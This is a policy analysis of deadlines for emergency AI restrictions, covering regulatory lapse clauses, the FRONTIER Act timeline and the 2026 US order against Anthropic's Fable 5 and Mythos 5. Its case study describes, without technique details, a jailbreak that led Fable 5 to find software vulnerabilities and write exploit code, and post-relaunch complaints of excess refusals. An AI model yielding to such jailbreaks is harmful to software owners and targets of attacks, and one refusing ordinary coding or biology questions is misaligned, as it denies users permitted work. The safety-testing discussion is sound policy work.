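| European Commission document after a skipped impact assessment | Three months from the proposal | Publish the evidence behind the proposal | The proposal goes ahead |
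| SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 (World Trade Organization) | "A reasonable period of time" | Seek the missing information and review the measure | Another government can bring a complaint |

### Limits that end the rule

Section 608 of the *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (SBA Office of Advocacy) is the clearest example of an assessment deadline that ends a rule if missed. A US agency that adopts a rule in an emergency can skip the first analysis of its effects on small entities, but it can only delay the final one. The agency must publish its reasons for the delay no later than the rule itself. If it has not prepared the final analysis within 180 days, the rule "shall lapse and have no effect".

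Delaying the analysis also leaves the rule open to challenge for longer. Small entities normally have up to a year from the agency's final action to sue over the analysis. If the agency has used the emergency delay, that year generally starts on the day the analysis becomes public (GovInfo).

The analysis concerns small businesses, small non-profit organisations and local governments serving fewer than 50,000 people. For a rule on AI models, an agency would estimate how many of these small entities the rule affects, describe the paperwork it requires of them, and explain why it rejected alternatives that would have burdened them less. The agency could do all this without testing a model or measuring the hazard. It can describe the effects in general terms where quantifying them is impracticable or unreliable, so a thin analysis might meet the deadline.

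Section 608 also does not cover most of the rules discussed here. It applies only when the agency first published a proposal, so an export rule that BIS issues without one is not subject to the 180-day deadline. An agency can also avoid the analysis by certifying, with a factual basis, that the rule will not significantly affect a substantial number of small entities. Drafters of an AI rule could copy the lapse clause, but they would have to specify a risk assessment themselves.

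California has a similar rule but requires more of the agency. The California Office of Administrative Law's *What is the emergency rulemaking process?* explains that an emergency regulation generally lasts 180 days. To make it permanent, the agency must complete the ordinary procedure, including public comment, within that time. If the agency misses that deadline, the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, repeals the regulation. If the emergency regulation amended an older one, the older text comes back into force.

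The state's Office of Administrative Law can approve two extensions of up to 90 days each, bringing the total to 360 days. To get an extension, the agency must have made "substantial progress" and worked diligently. According to Capitol Weekly, it must also show that the emergency circumstances have not changed. If the agency files the completed work on time, the regulation stays in force during the office's review, which can take another 30 working days.

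Agencies do use the extensions. The California Building Standards Commission's *Emergency Rulemaking* records that a state health planning office filed emergency building standards on 18 January 2019. By 17 April, about halfway through the 180 days, the office was asking for another 90 days to finish the ordinary procedure.

Under Article 66 of the GDPR, a national data-protection authority can adopt urgent measures for up to three months. It must state how long they will last, but it has no duty to carry out an assessment. If it thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent opinion or binding decision. The Board then has two weeks to answer, according to DATUREX's *Art. 66 GDPR Urgency procedure*.

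The Hamburg authority's ban on Facebook's use of WhatsApp data shows how little time a three-month limit leaves. Hamburg imposed the ban on 10 May 2021, according to JD Supra, so it could last only until August. When the Board declined in July to order final measures, Hamburg could not extend the ban under the same article. Three months was enough for the Board to consider the request, but a new technical investigation would have had to start almost immediately to finish in time.

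### Limits that leave the rule in force

US workplace law sets a deadline for assessment but no fixed end date for the emergency rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard that takes effect on publication if workers face "grave danger" from a toxic substance or new hazard. Under the statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, the emergency standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which the government must adopt within six months. The emergency standard stays in force "until superseded", and the statute does not say what happens if the six months pass without a replacement.

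The regulations make this less clear. One of them, as published by FindLaw, says that a federal emergency standard "may not exceed six (6) months". That rule is about what states must do when OSHA issues such a standard, and a regulation cannot override the statute. An employer would still cite it in court to argue that a standard had expired after six months.

Six months is also short for the work involved. The statute allows 30 days for comments on a proposal, up to 30 more to announce a hearing if someone requests one, and 60 days after the hearing to decide. If OSHA uses an advisory committee, that step alone can take up to 270 days. Another regulation, in the eCFR, directs officials to speed up the proceeding "to the extent practicable" because the period is so short.

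In June 2021, OSHA issued an emergency standard on COVID-19 in healthcare. It withdrew most of the standard that December because it could not finish a permanent one by the deadline, although it still considered the danger to health workers serious. Nurses' unions asked the federal appeals court in Washington to make OSHA keep the emergency standard and complete the permanent one, but the court refused in *In re National Nurses United* (2022). Workers lost the protection because the permanent standard was late, even though the statute did not clearly require that result.

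The European Commission's deadline is weaker still. Its *General principles of 'better regulation'* (2023) requires a department to get approval before it skips an impact assessment, and to record the exception in the memorandum accompanying the proposal. The Commission then has three months to publish a staff document with its evidence. The deadline is an internal commitment, and missing it does not stop the proposal.

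Three months is too short for the full assessment that the European Commission skipped. Under the Commission's 2021 guidelines, public consultation alone normally takes 12 weeks. The department must also submit its draft to an internal quality board at least four weeks before the board meets. The staff document is therefore a summary of existing evidence, not a late impact assessment. It can still be useful if it arrives before the Parliament and the ministers vote, because they can then use it to change the law without having to repeal a rule.

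### "A reasonable period of time"

The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets a flexible time limit instead of a fixed one. Its SPS Agreement normally requires a scientific risk assessment for measures on food safety and animal and plant health. Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the government must seek the information needed for "a more objective assessment of risk" and review the measure within a reasonable period of time.

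The leading case concerned Japan's demand that exporters test their pest treatments separately on each variety of certain fruits and nuts. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a reasonable period depends on the circumstances, including the difficulty of obtaining the missing information and the nature of the provisional measure. Japan had been under the duty to review for about four years, which was too long because the panel had found that Japan could collect the information relatively easily.

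In 2006, another panel ruled on six EU countries' bans on genetically modified crops that the EU had approved. It rejected the Article 5.7 defence because there was enough evidence to carry out a risk assessment. A government therefore cannot call a measure provisional just because it disagrees with an existing assessment.

A government that takes too long loses the protection of Article 5.7 and must justify its measure with a proper risk assessment. But another government has to bring a case to enforce this, which usually takes years, and a ruling only requires the losing government to change its measure in future. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so the losing government can often stall a ruling by appealing.

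The SPS Agreement would not apply to a restriction on an AI model, but the Appellate Body's test is sensible. If evaluators could settle the question in six weeks, a two-year provisional ban would be hard to defend. But a company would learn whether the period was reasonable only long after the restriction had harmed it, so a fixed number of days is better for an order against a single company.

### The FRONTIER Act clock

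Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill described above, limits the assessment window mainly by setting end dates for provisional orders. A provisional order lapses 45 days after the developer receives it, unless a final order replaces it sooner. It also lapses seven days after the Secretary of Commerce rules on a hearing request, if that comes first.

In the slowest case, counting the day of receipt as day 0, the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, and the Secretary uses the full 30 days and rules on day 40. Seven days after the ruling would be day 47, but the 45-day limit comes first. The Secretary cannot issue a final order before the ruling, and so has only five days to issue one. A careful Secretary would act by day 44, because the final order is valid only if the provisional order is still in effect, and a developer could argue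 that the provisional order lapses as day 45 begins.

An earlier request can shorten the window:

| Day of hearing request | Latest day for the ruling | Day the provisional order lapses, if the ruling comes on its last day |
|---|---|---|
| No request | None needed | 45 |
| 1 | 31 | 38 |
| 5 | 35 | 42 |
| 8 | 38 | 45 |
| 10 | 40 | 45 |

A developer that asks on day 1 shortens the government's assessment by up to a week, but also has less time to prepare its own case. A faster ruling shortens the window further. If the Secretary rules on day 20, the provisional order lapses on day 27. A Secretary who wants more time for testing therefore has a reason to delay the hearing, which is bad for a developer that has done nothing wrong.

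Section 8 also does not directly penalise a late ruling, because the seven days start only when the Secretary rules. If the developer asks on day 1, the ruling is due by day 31, but a Secretary who waited until day 43 would still have until day 45 to issue a final order. A Secretary who had not ruled by day 45 would lose the power to issue a final order. Drafters could fix this by starting the seven days when the Secretary rules or when the ruling is due, whichever comes first.

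The EU code's 20 business days of testing take 28 calendar days. If evaluators got access on day 5, they would finish on day 33 and have a week to write up their results before a ruling on day 40. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 1, the ruling would be due on day 31, before the tests were over. A four-week review of how the company uses the model internally would fit only if it ran at the same time as the tests.

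The final order then lasts 90 days, so one issued on day 44 ends on day 134 unless the Secretary renews it. Each renewal can last up to 90 days, and there is no limit on the number of renewals. Each also needs a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time". This is a good requirement, but Section 8 does not oblige the government to gather new facts, so the Secretary may have to decide whether to renew before anyone has done the tests.

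### Adding up the work

The best starting point for choosing a length is a list of the tests that could change the decision. The 90 days in the sample order against the pathogen model come from a schedule like this one, which uses invented but plausible times:

| Task | Days | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Company gives evaluators access | 3 | 8 March |
| Capability tests (20 business days) | 28 | 5 April |
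| First attack on the filter (ten working days) | 14 | 19 April |
| Company repairs the filter and testers attack it again | 21 | 10 May |
| Evaluators write up the results and the company checks them for errors | 14 | 24 May |
| Officials decide | 10 | 3 June |

The schedule leaves out anything that would not affect the order. A review of the company's internal use of the model might be valuable, but the sample order allows internal testing and restricts only public release, so the decision does not depend on that review. The schedule includes one repeat of the filter test because first attempts often fail. Without the repeat, the order could end in mid-May, but if the first attempt failed, officials would have no usable result.

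Officials should also ask for results as they arrive. If the capability tests show by 5 April that the model gives amateurs no useful help, testers don't need to spend the next two months attacking its filter.

### What another week is worth

More testing is useful only if it makes a mistake less likely, and each week of it costs money if the model is safe. The ministry's example can show when to stop testing. As before, the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model causes $2bn of harm a month, and the restriction costs $60m a month, or about $14m a week. Suppose also that nobody notices a danger the tests missed until ten months after release.

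Catching the danger then avoids $20bn of harm but means paying for ten more months of restriction, which costs $600m. The net gain is $19.4bn. If an extra week of testing reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model by one percentage point, the expected gain is 5% × 1% × $19.4bn, or about $10m. The extra week costs $14m if the model is safe, which is 95% likely, so its expected cost is about $13m. The week is worthwhile only if it cuts the miss rate by at least 1.4 points. In general:

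*smallest worthwhile fall in the miss rate per week = (1 − p) × weekly cost of the restriction ÷ (p × net loss from a missed danger)*

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous. With some invented miss rates, the calculation looks like this:

| Weeks of testing | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Average fall per extra week | Worth the extra time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | | |
| 4 | 15% | 8.3 points | Yes |
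| 8 | 8% | 1.75 points | Yes, narrowly |
| 12 | 6% | 0.5 points | No |

The ministry should allow about eight weeks of testing. If the restriction cost only $6m a month, an extra week would need to cut the miss rate by 0.13 points to be worthwhile, and the ministry could justify twelve weeks. A complete ban therefore needs a quicker assessment than a cheap filter, which can stay in place during slow, careful testing.

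Nobody knows real miss rates this precisely, but officials can ask evaluators what they would do with another two weeks. The extra time is probably worth little if evaluators would run the same benchmarks again, but it could be worth a great deal if they would run the first trial with human volunteers.

### The pace of new releases

The median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days in the first part of 2026, compared with about 170 days in 2023, according to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026). A leading lab would have made about one release during a 180-day assessment window in 2023, and would make more than three at the 2026 pace.

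| Window | Number of 49-day gaps it spans |
|---|---|
| 45 days | 0.9 |
| 90 days | 1.8 |
| 180 days | 3.7 |
| 360 days (California's maximum before final review) | 7.3 |

This comparison is rough, because the article does not name the tracker and a release may be a small update that leaves the dangerous ability unchanged. Still, the six-month limits in older laws come from fields where the hazard, such as a toxic solvent, stays roughly the same during the study. An AI developer may replace the model within six months.

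When an order restricts one model, the company may have stopped selling that model by the time a 180-day assessment is finished. The order may still matter if it also covers models derived from the original, but officials then need to know whether the successor has the same ability, and they cannot learn that from the old tests. A general rule covers every model above its threshold, so officials may learn little about the models it now restricts from an assessment of the one that prompted it. The drafters could require evaluators to assess both the model that caused the concern and the most capable model available 30 days before the assessment deadline.

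Faster releases can also make a restriction less useful. Within about three weeks in April 2026, Google, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek published open-weight models. If one of these could do what the restricted model does, the restriction would mostly burden one company. A decision that was right at first may therefore be wrong 100 days later, even if the first risk assessment was accurate.

Four weeks of testing fits within a 49-day gap and leaves three weeks for access, writing and a decision, so the pace is not a reason to squeeze all testing into a week. The longer sample schedule does not fit, so its early results matter more. If a new model appears in May, evaluators can use the capability results from 5 April as a baseline.

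### Short windows with renewal, or one long window

Officials who expect to need about six months can issue a single 180-day order, or a 90-day order that they may renew once. The main advantage of the shorter order is that someone has to justify renewing it.

Suppose tests show on day 70 that the model is safe, but nobody lifts the order before its end date. At $2m a day, the remaining 110 days of a 180-day order would cost $220m, compared with $40m for the remaining 20 days of a 90-day order. Conditions for lifting the order early should prevent this waste, but only if the order states them clearly and officials apply them promptly. A shorter window limits the loss if that doesn't happen.

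Suppose the tests need 120 days and officials forget to renew the restriction, so the company releases the model for the last 30 days. With a 5% chance of danger, the expected harm is $100m and ending the restriction early saves $60m, so the lapse has a net cost of $40m. If strong early evidence had put the chance of danger at 30%, the expected harm would be $600m and the net cost $540m. Short windows are therefore most suitable when the early evidence is weak, which is also when a company has the most reason to object to a long one.

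Very short windows create administrative work without helping officials learn more about the risk. To keep a 30-day order in force for six months, officials must renew it five times and draft a new finding each time. Evaluators may also choose quick tests that will be ready for the next renewal over slower ones that would settle the question. The company cannot tell its customers whether the model will be available next month.

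The opposite danger is that renewal becomes a formality. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by requiring a new finding, but it does not limit the number of renewals or require the government to show what it has learned since the last one. California requires progress and allows only two extensions. Under US workplace law, OSHA can likewise renew an employer's temporary exemption only twice. Each exemption lasts at most a year, and the employer must apply for renewal at least 90 days before it ends. The same statute, however, sets no such limit on OSHA's own emergency standards.

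The first window of an AI order should be long enough for the planned tests and one repeat, so that the order doesn't always need renewal. Any renewal should be shorter than the first window and require a new finding and a list of the tests completed, the tests remaining and the reasons for the delay. With a first window of 90 days and at most two renewals of 45 days each, the sample order could last no longer than 180 days. Officials who still wanted the restriction after that would have to use an ordinary rule or ask the legislature for a law.

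If the order lapses automatically, a developer that wants the restriction to end has an incentive to delay giving evaluators the model, because the lost days still count toward the window. The order could extend the window by one day for each day the developer is late in providing access. Delays by the government's own evaluators should not extend it. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no such extension, so a developer that stalled for two weeks would use up almost a third of the 45 days.

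## Gathering evidence while the rule is in force

An early restriction gives officials time to assess a model, but it can make the assessment harder, because a model nobody may use produces no new evidence about how people use it. The two clearest cases are the US order against Claude Fable 5 in 2026 and Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023. Both restrictions ended within a month, before either government had published an assessment of the danger.

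### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5's safeguards included *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

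According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers including the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had already spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

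Amazon's researchers soon did, with a method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly took the findings to Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the issue with US officials, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It used export-control powers, though it is disputed whether these apply to hosted models. Commerce did not publish the letter, but journalists obtained it. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main clause, which required a licence "until further notice" before any foreign person anywhere could have either of two Anthropic models. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis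 for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. The letter did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It therefore had to work out for itself which problem to fix.

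Security experts objected within two days. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order and adopt an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. The letter began with 54 signatories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, and had nearly 150 by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

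On 18 June, four members of Congress, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who introduced the two federal shutdown bills a month later, wrote to Commerce asking for the evidence. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) contains twelve questions. The members wanted to see the technical evaluations behind the order and to know whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction. They requested answers by 26 June.

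On that day, Commerce partly lifted the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and it returned to the public the next day. The controls, imposed after the models had been available for three days, had lasted 18 days.

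### What the tests found

Most of what the public knows about the testing comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its product back on the market. Its 30 June account describes two sets of tests, one on other models and one on a new classifier.

In the first, Anthropic gave weaker models the tasks from Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic says eight models, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code demonstrating how to exploit the one vulnerability. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

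This has some independent support. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports the open letter's argument that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also concluded that the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

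Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report itself. In her account for the company, she calls the order misguided and explains that the researchers used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Anthropic gave her the report, though she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She appears to have been the only outside expert who had read it at the time, so nobody else could check her reading.

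The evidence on the other side is thinner. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a report that a red-team leader at the UK institute had described "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly before the order. That would have been a much better reason to act than Amazon's findings. But the article is second-hand, and it says Fable 5 returned to users in mid-June, which contradicts Anthropic's timeline. Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

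The second set of tests concerned the repair. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers only one technique, so it is little guide to how the classifier would do against a new variation. Anthropic also did not say how many attempts the figure is based on. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed, testers need about 300 attempts with no successes.

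The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, but Anthropic did not say how many more. If, for example, it wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of a million harmless requests a day and stopped ten real attacks, there would be 5,000 more false alarms, or 500 for each attack stopped. Each false alarm may do little harm, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and the user still gets an answer. Still, an assessor needs the rates of both false alarms and missed attacks to judge whether the repair was worthwhile. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the relaunch, some users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and of refusals to answer basic biology questions.

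Moussouris had predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The false alarms support her second prediction. The 99% figure counts against the first, unless attackers can easily get around the new classifier by asking differently.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, also examined the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is reassuring about Fable 5. But if the old safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's view doesn't justify the order restricting the model or explain why officials changed their minds after the repair.

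### Evidence or settlement?

The argument that evidence ended the order rests on the technical work. Anthropic's staff met with officials almost every day and repaired the specific fault, and CAISI tested the result. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

But the most important evidence was available from the start. Anthropic argued on 12 June that other public models could do the same things, but the order stayed in force for more than two weeks. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the company had also agreed by 30 June to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. None of these promises would show whether Amazon's technique was dangerous.

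Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back first, to organisations the government had approved. Officials seem to have based this decision on who would use the model, and they did not need the new classifier for that. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick said Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", but Axios found it unclear exactly how the department's concerns had been addressed.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the original order "was based on our evaluation" of the risks and not on a phone call. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review. His answers suggest that somebody in the government assessed the models, but they give no details of the tests or the results.

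The public record therefore fits a negotiated settlement that included a technical repair. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Officials may have had better, unpublished evidence, and a government can have good reasons to keep details of a vulnerability secret for a while. Once the company has fixed the fault, the government has less reason to withhold the question it asked and the general result.

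A lawsuit might have brought out more evidence. Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued on 23 June, argued that all frontier models could find such flaws, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. If the case had continued, the government might have had to answer that argument. But the company had dropped its claims by 7 July (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No court ruled on the order or the evidence for it.

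### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, did not properly inform the people concerned, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

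On 11 April the authority gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and ask users to confirm their age. It gave the company longer to introduce proper age verification. OpenAI made the first changes, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline.

The authority continued its investigation for almost 20 months after that. In December 2024 it found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had failed to report the March 2023 breach to it, and had not protected children properly. It fined the company €15m and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine. The appeal concerned the final decision, so the ruling did not directly settle whether the four-week restriction had been justified.

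| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | ChatGPT in Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the restriction | 18 days | About four weeks |
| Conditions for lifting it | None in the first letter | Published after 12 days, with dates |
| What the company did | Repaired one fault and made wider promises | Changed its notices and user controls, and promised age verification |
| Official findings | None published before the order ended | Published almost 20 months after ChatGPT returned |
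| Court | The customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling | A Rome court annulled the later fine |

Italy's restriction also ended in a settlement, but a more transparent one. Anyone could read the list of conditions and check whether OpenAI had added an age question or a form for objecting. But OpenAI could take all the required actions without anyone finding out whether its training had been lawful. This may have been sensible, because the authority could investigate the training from documents while ChatGPT was running, and a ban until December 2024 would have been very costly.

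### Writing down the question and the answer that would lift the rule

Officials in the Fable 5 case could have been asking several questions. In his letter, Lutnick warned that foreign military intelligence might get the models. That risk depends mostly on who the users are. Amazon warned in its report that a jailbreak might help attackers, which evaluators can test. CAISI's reported view concerns the strength of the safeguards as a whole. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, so an order needs to state which one matters.

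Just Security suggested that Commerce publish the threat it was addressing and the steps that would end the restriction. Officials could do this without revealing how a jailbreak works. For Fable 5, they might have written: "Does this technique let people carry out attacks they could not carry out with models already available to the public?"

As with any criterion for rescinding an order, regulators should decide before anyone runs the test which result would lift the order and which would keep it in force, and write both down. If nobody can think of a result that would keep the order in force, the test won't affect the decision.

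The passing score has to allow for some failures. The political scientist Andrew Reddie points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak. An order that required this would never end. A better condition would set a maximum for the harm a jailbreak allows and a minimum for the effort it takes to find one.

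Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find the technique

On this scale, Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in keeping the threshold for action high, so a government could adopt the criteria but should set its own threshold.

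### Testing against existing models

In a *baseline test*, evaluators give the same tasks to the restricted model and to models that people can already use. It is one of the easiest tests to run during an order, because evaluators can often get the other models the same day. It also measures how much danger the restricted model adds, which is what matters most for the restriction.

The choice of tasks matters. In Anthropic's comparison, all eight models could write the one demonstration from Amazon's report, so the test could not show which model is best. The result shows that the technique had not so far produced anything special, but leaves open whether it would also work on harder tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any such ability, but it did not publish a test on harder tasks.

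Evaluators could settle this by choosing 100 tasks that range from easy to very hard and running them in four ways. These results are invented:

| What evaluators test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Restricted model, safeguards working normally | 4 |
| Restricted model, using the jailbreak | 34 |
| Best model already available to the public | 31 |
| Restricted model with no safeguards | 70 |

The jailbreak lets an attacker complete 34 tasks, only three more than the 31 they could complete with the public model. With 100 tasks, a gap that small could easily be chance. The jailbreak would look serious if evaluators compared 34 with 4 instead. If it had allowed 65 tasks, the gap of 34 over the public model would be strong evidence of danger. The last row shows how much capability remains behind the safeguards, and therefore how much a better jailbreak might release.

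Officials also need to decide which models count as available. A company can withdraw a hosted model such as GPT-5.5 if a government orders it to, but it can't withdraw an open-weight one. If only hosted models match the restricted one, officials might reasonably conclude that they should restrict those too. The congressional letter asked Commerce about this, including whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

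Always using the latest models as the baseline can also hide a gradual rise in danger. If each new release completes five more tasks than the last, each adds little compared with its predecessor, but after six releases the total has risen by 30. Evaluators can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the best public model on a date a year earlier. This second comparison would show that the overall danger has grown and that a general rule may be better, though not that restricting a single model is worthwhile.

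### Access to the model, logs and staff

Evaluators can run baseline tests with little more than the model, but other questions require the developer's records and people. For example, evaluators need logs of real conversations to find out whether attackers have already used a jailbreak, and they need the engineers who built the monitoring to explain what it would miss.

One way to get this access is *embedded assessment*, in which independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of its own staff. Charnock and colleagues propose that these evaluators should see whatever employees doing similar risk work can see, and that a company should give a specific reason for refusing a request. They also recommend keeping evaluators there continuously and agreeing the terms in advance. A government with a 45-day order would then not lose days while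 lawyers negotiate confidentiality and security rules.

The inquiry at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack shows how limited access weakens evaluators' findings. METR and Redwood Research could not directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their findings would have been much firmer with more staff and direct access.

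Embedded evaluators could have checked Anthropic's 99% figure by examining the individual attempts and trying variations. However, they may also see trade secrets unrelated to their work and take up employees' time. Supervision, vetting and limits on what evaluators can take away reduce the risk to trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues focus on risks from a company's internal use of AI. Remote access to the model and the relevant logs may be enough for a dispute about one public jailbreak.

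Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but a company may break a voluntary commitment if it expects the findings to be bad, so an order should still require companies to give evaluators access.

### The evidence a shutdown destroys

A complete shutdown cuts off evidence about real use. People stop reporting faults, monitors have no conversations to examine, and attackers stop revealing which techniques they are trying. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order arrived, so there was little usage data, and no more came in for the next 18 days.

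The existing data may also disappear. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. If it deletes the data on schedule, conversations from 9 to 12 June would be gone by about 12 July. The controls ended before then, but a 45-day order issued on 12 June would have lasted until late July, and evaluators would have had no record of public use for its last two weeks. An order should therefore include a duty to preserve data, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, and limit who can read the logs, because they contain private conversations.

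The Commerce letter also kept the models from some of the people who could assess them. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees and reportedly cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). If so, the government interrupted one of the few outside bodies able to tell it whether the danger was real. An exemption for evaluators, like the one in the sample order, would have avoided this.

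Officials can often reduce the danger while keeping some of the evidence:

| Restriction | Evidence that continues | What evaluators miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shutdown | Old logs, if the company preserves them | All new tests and new use |
| Evaluators and safety staff only | Capability, baseline and safeguard tests | Ordinary use and real attacks |
| Approved organisations only | Some professional use, with users who can report problems | Behaviour of the general public and most attackers |
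| Public use with a stricter filter | Ordinary use, false alarms and attempts to get past the filter | What users would have done with the blocked answers |

The 26 June letter moved Mythos 5 from the first row to the third. Approved partners can show how useful the model is to defenders, but they are a poor sample for estimating misuse, because officials chose them for being trustworthy. They also produce much less data. Suppose one conversation in 200,000 is a serious attack. With two million conversations a day, monitors have about ten attacks a day to study. If approved partners have 20,000 conversations a day, monitors would see only one attack every ten days, even if the partners attempted attacks at the same rate as the public.

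For this reason, a stricter filter is often the most useful restriction for an assessment, provided that it works. Attackers keep trying, so evaluators can examine the attempts it blocks and search samples of allowed conversations for attempts it missed. After the relaunch, Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. If officials can require the filter within hours, they can collect such evidence from the start.

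Some dangers are too great to study by leaving the model open and waiting to see what happens. A single successful request for help with a pathogen, for example, could be catastrophic. In these cases, evaluators can give volunteers supervised access in a secure setting, on tasks that resemble the dangerous work without producing anything harmful. They learn less about how real attackers behave, but they can still measure whether the model helps.

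In the Italian case, the shutdown did less damage to the evidence. The main question was whether OpenAI had lawfully used personal data before the order, and the regulator could answer that from the company's documents whether or not Italians could use ChatGPT. Officials should check what kind of evidence they need before assuming that a shutdown will spoil it.

### An assessor independent of both sides

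The organizations that handled the Fable 5 evidence had interests in the result. Anthropic wanted its models back. Amazon, which found the jailbreak, invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so a finding that the danger had been small would have embarrassed its own secretary. It is therefore important for somebody else to repeat the tests, although these interests do not make them wrong.

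The UK institute would have been a good candidate, since it had tested Fable 5 before release, but it depends on developers for access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give it Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, the first time the institute had been left out, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had given similar US organisations access. Later that month, the institute was due to miss further models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

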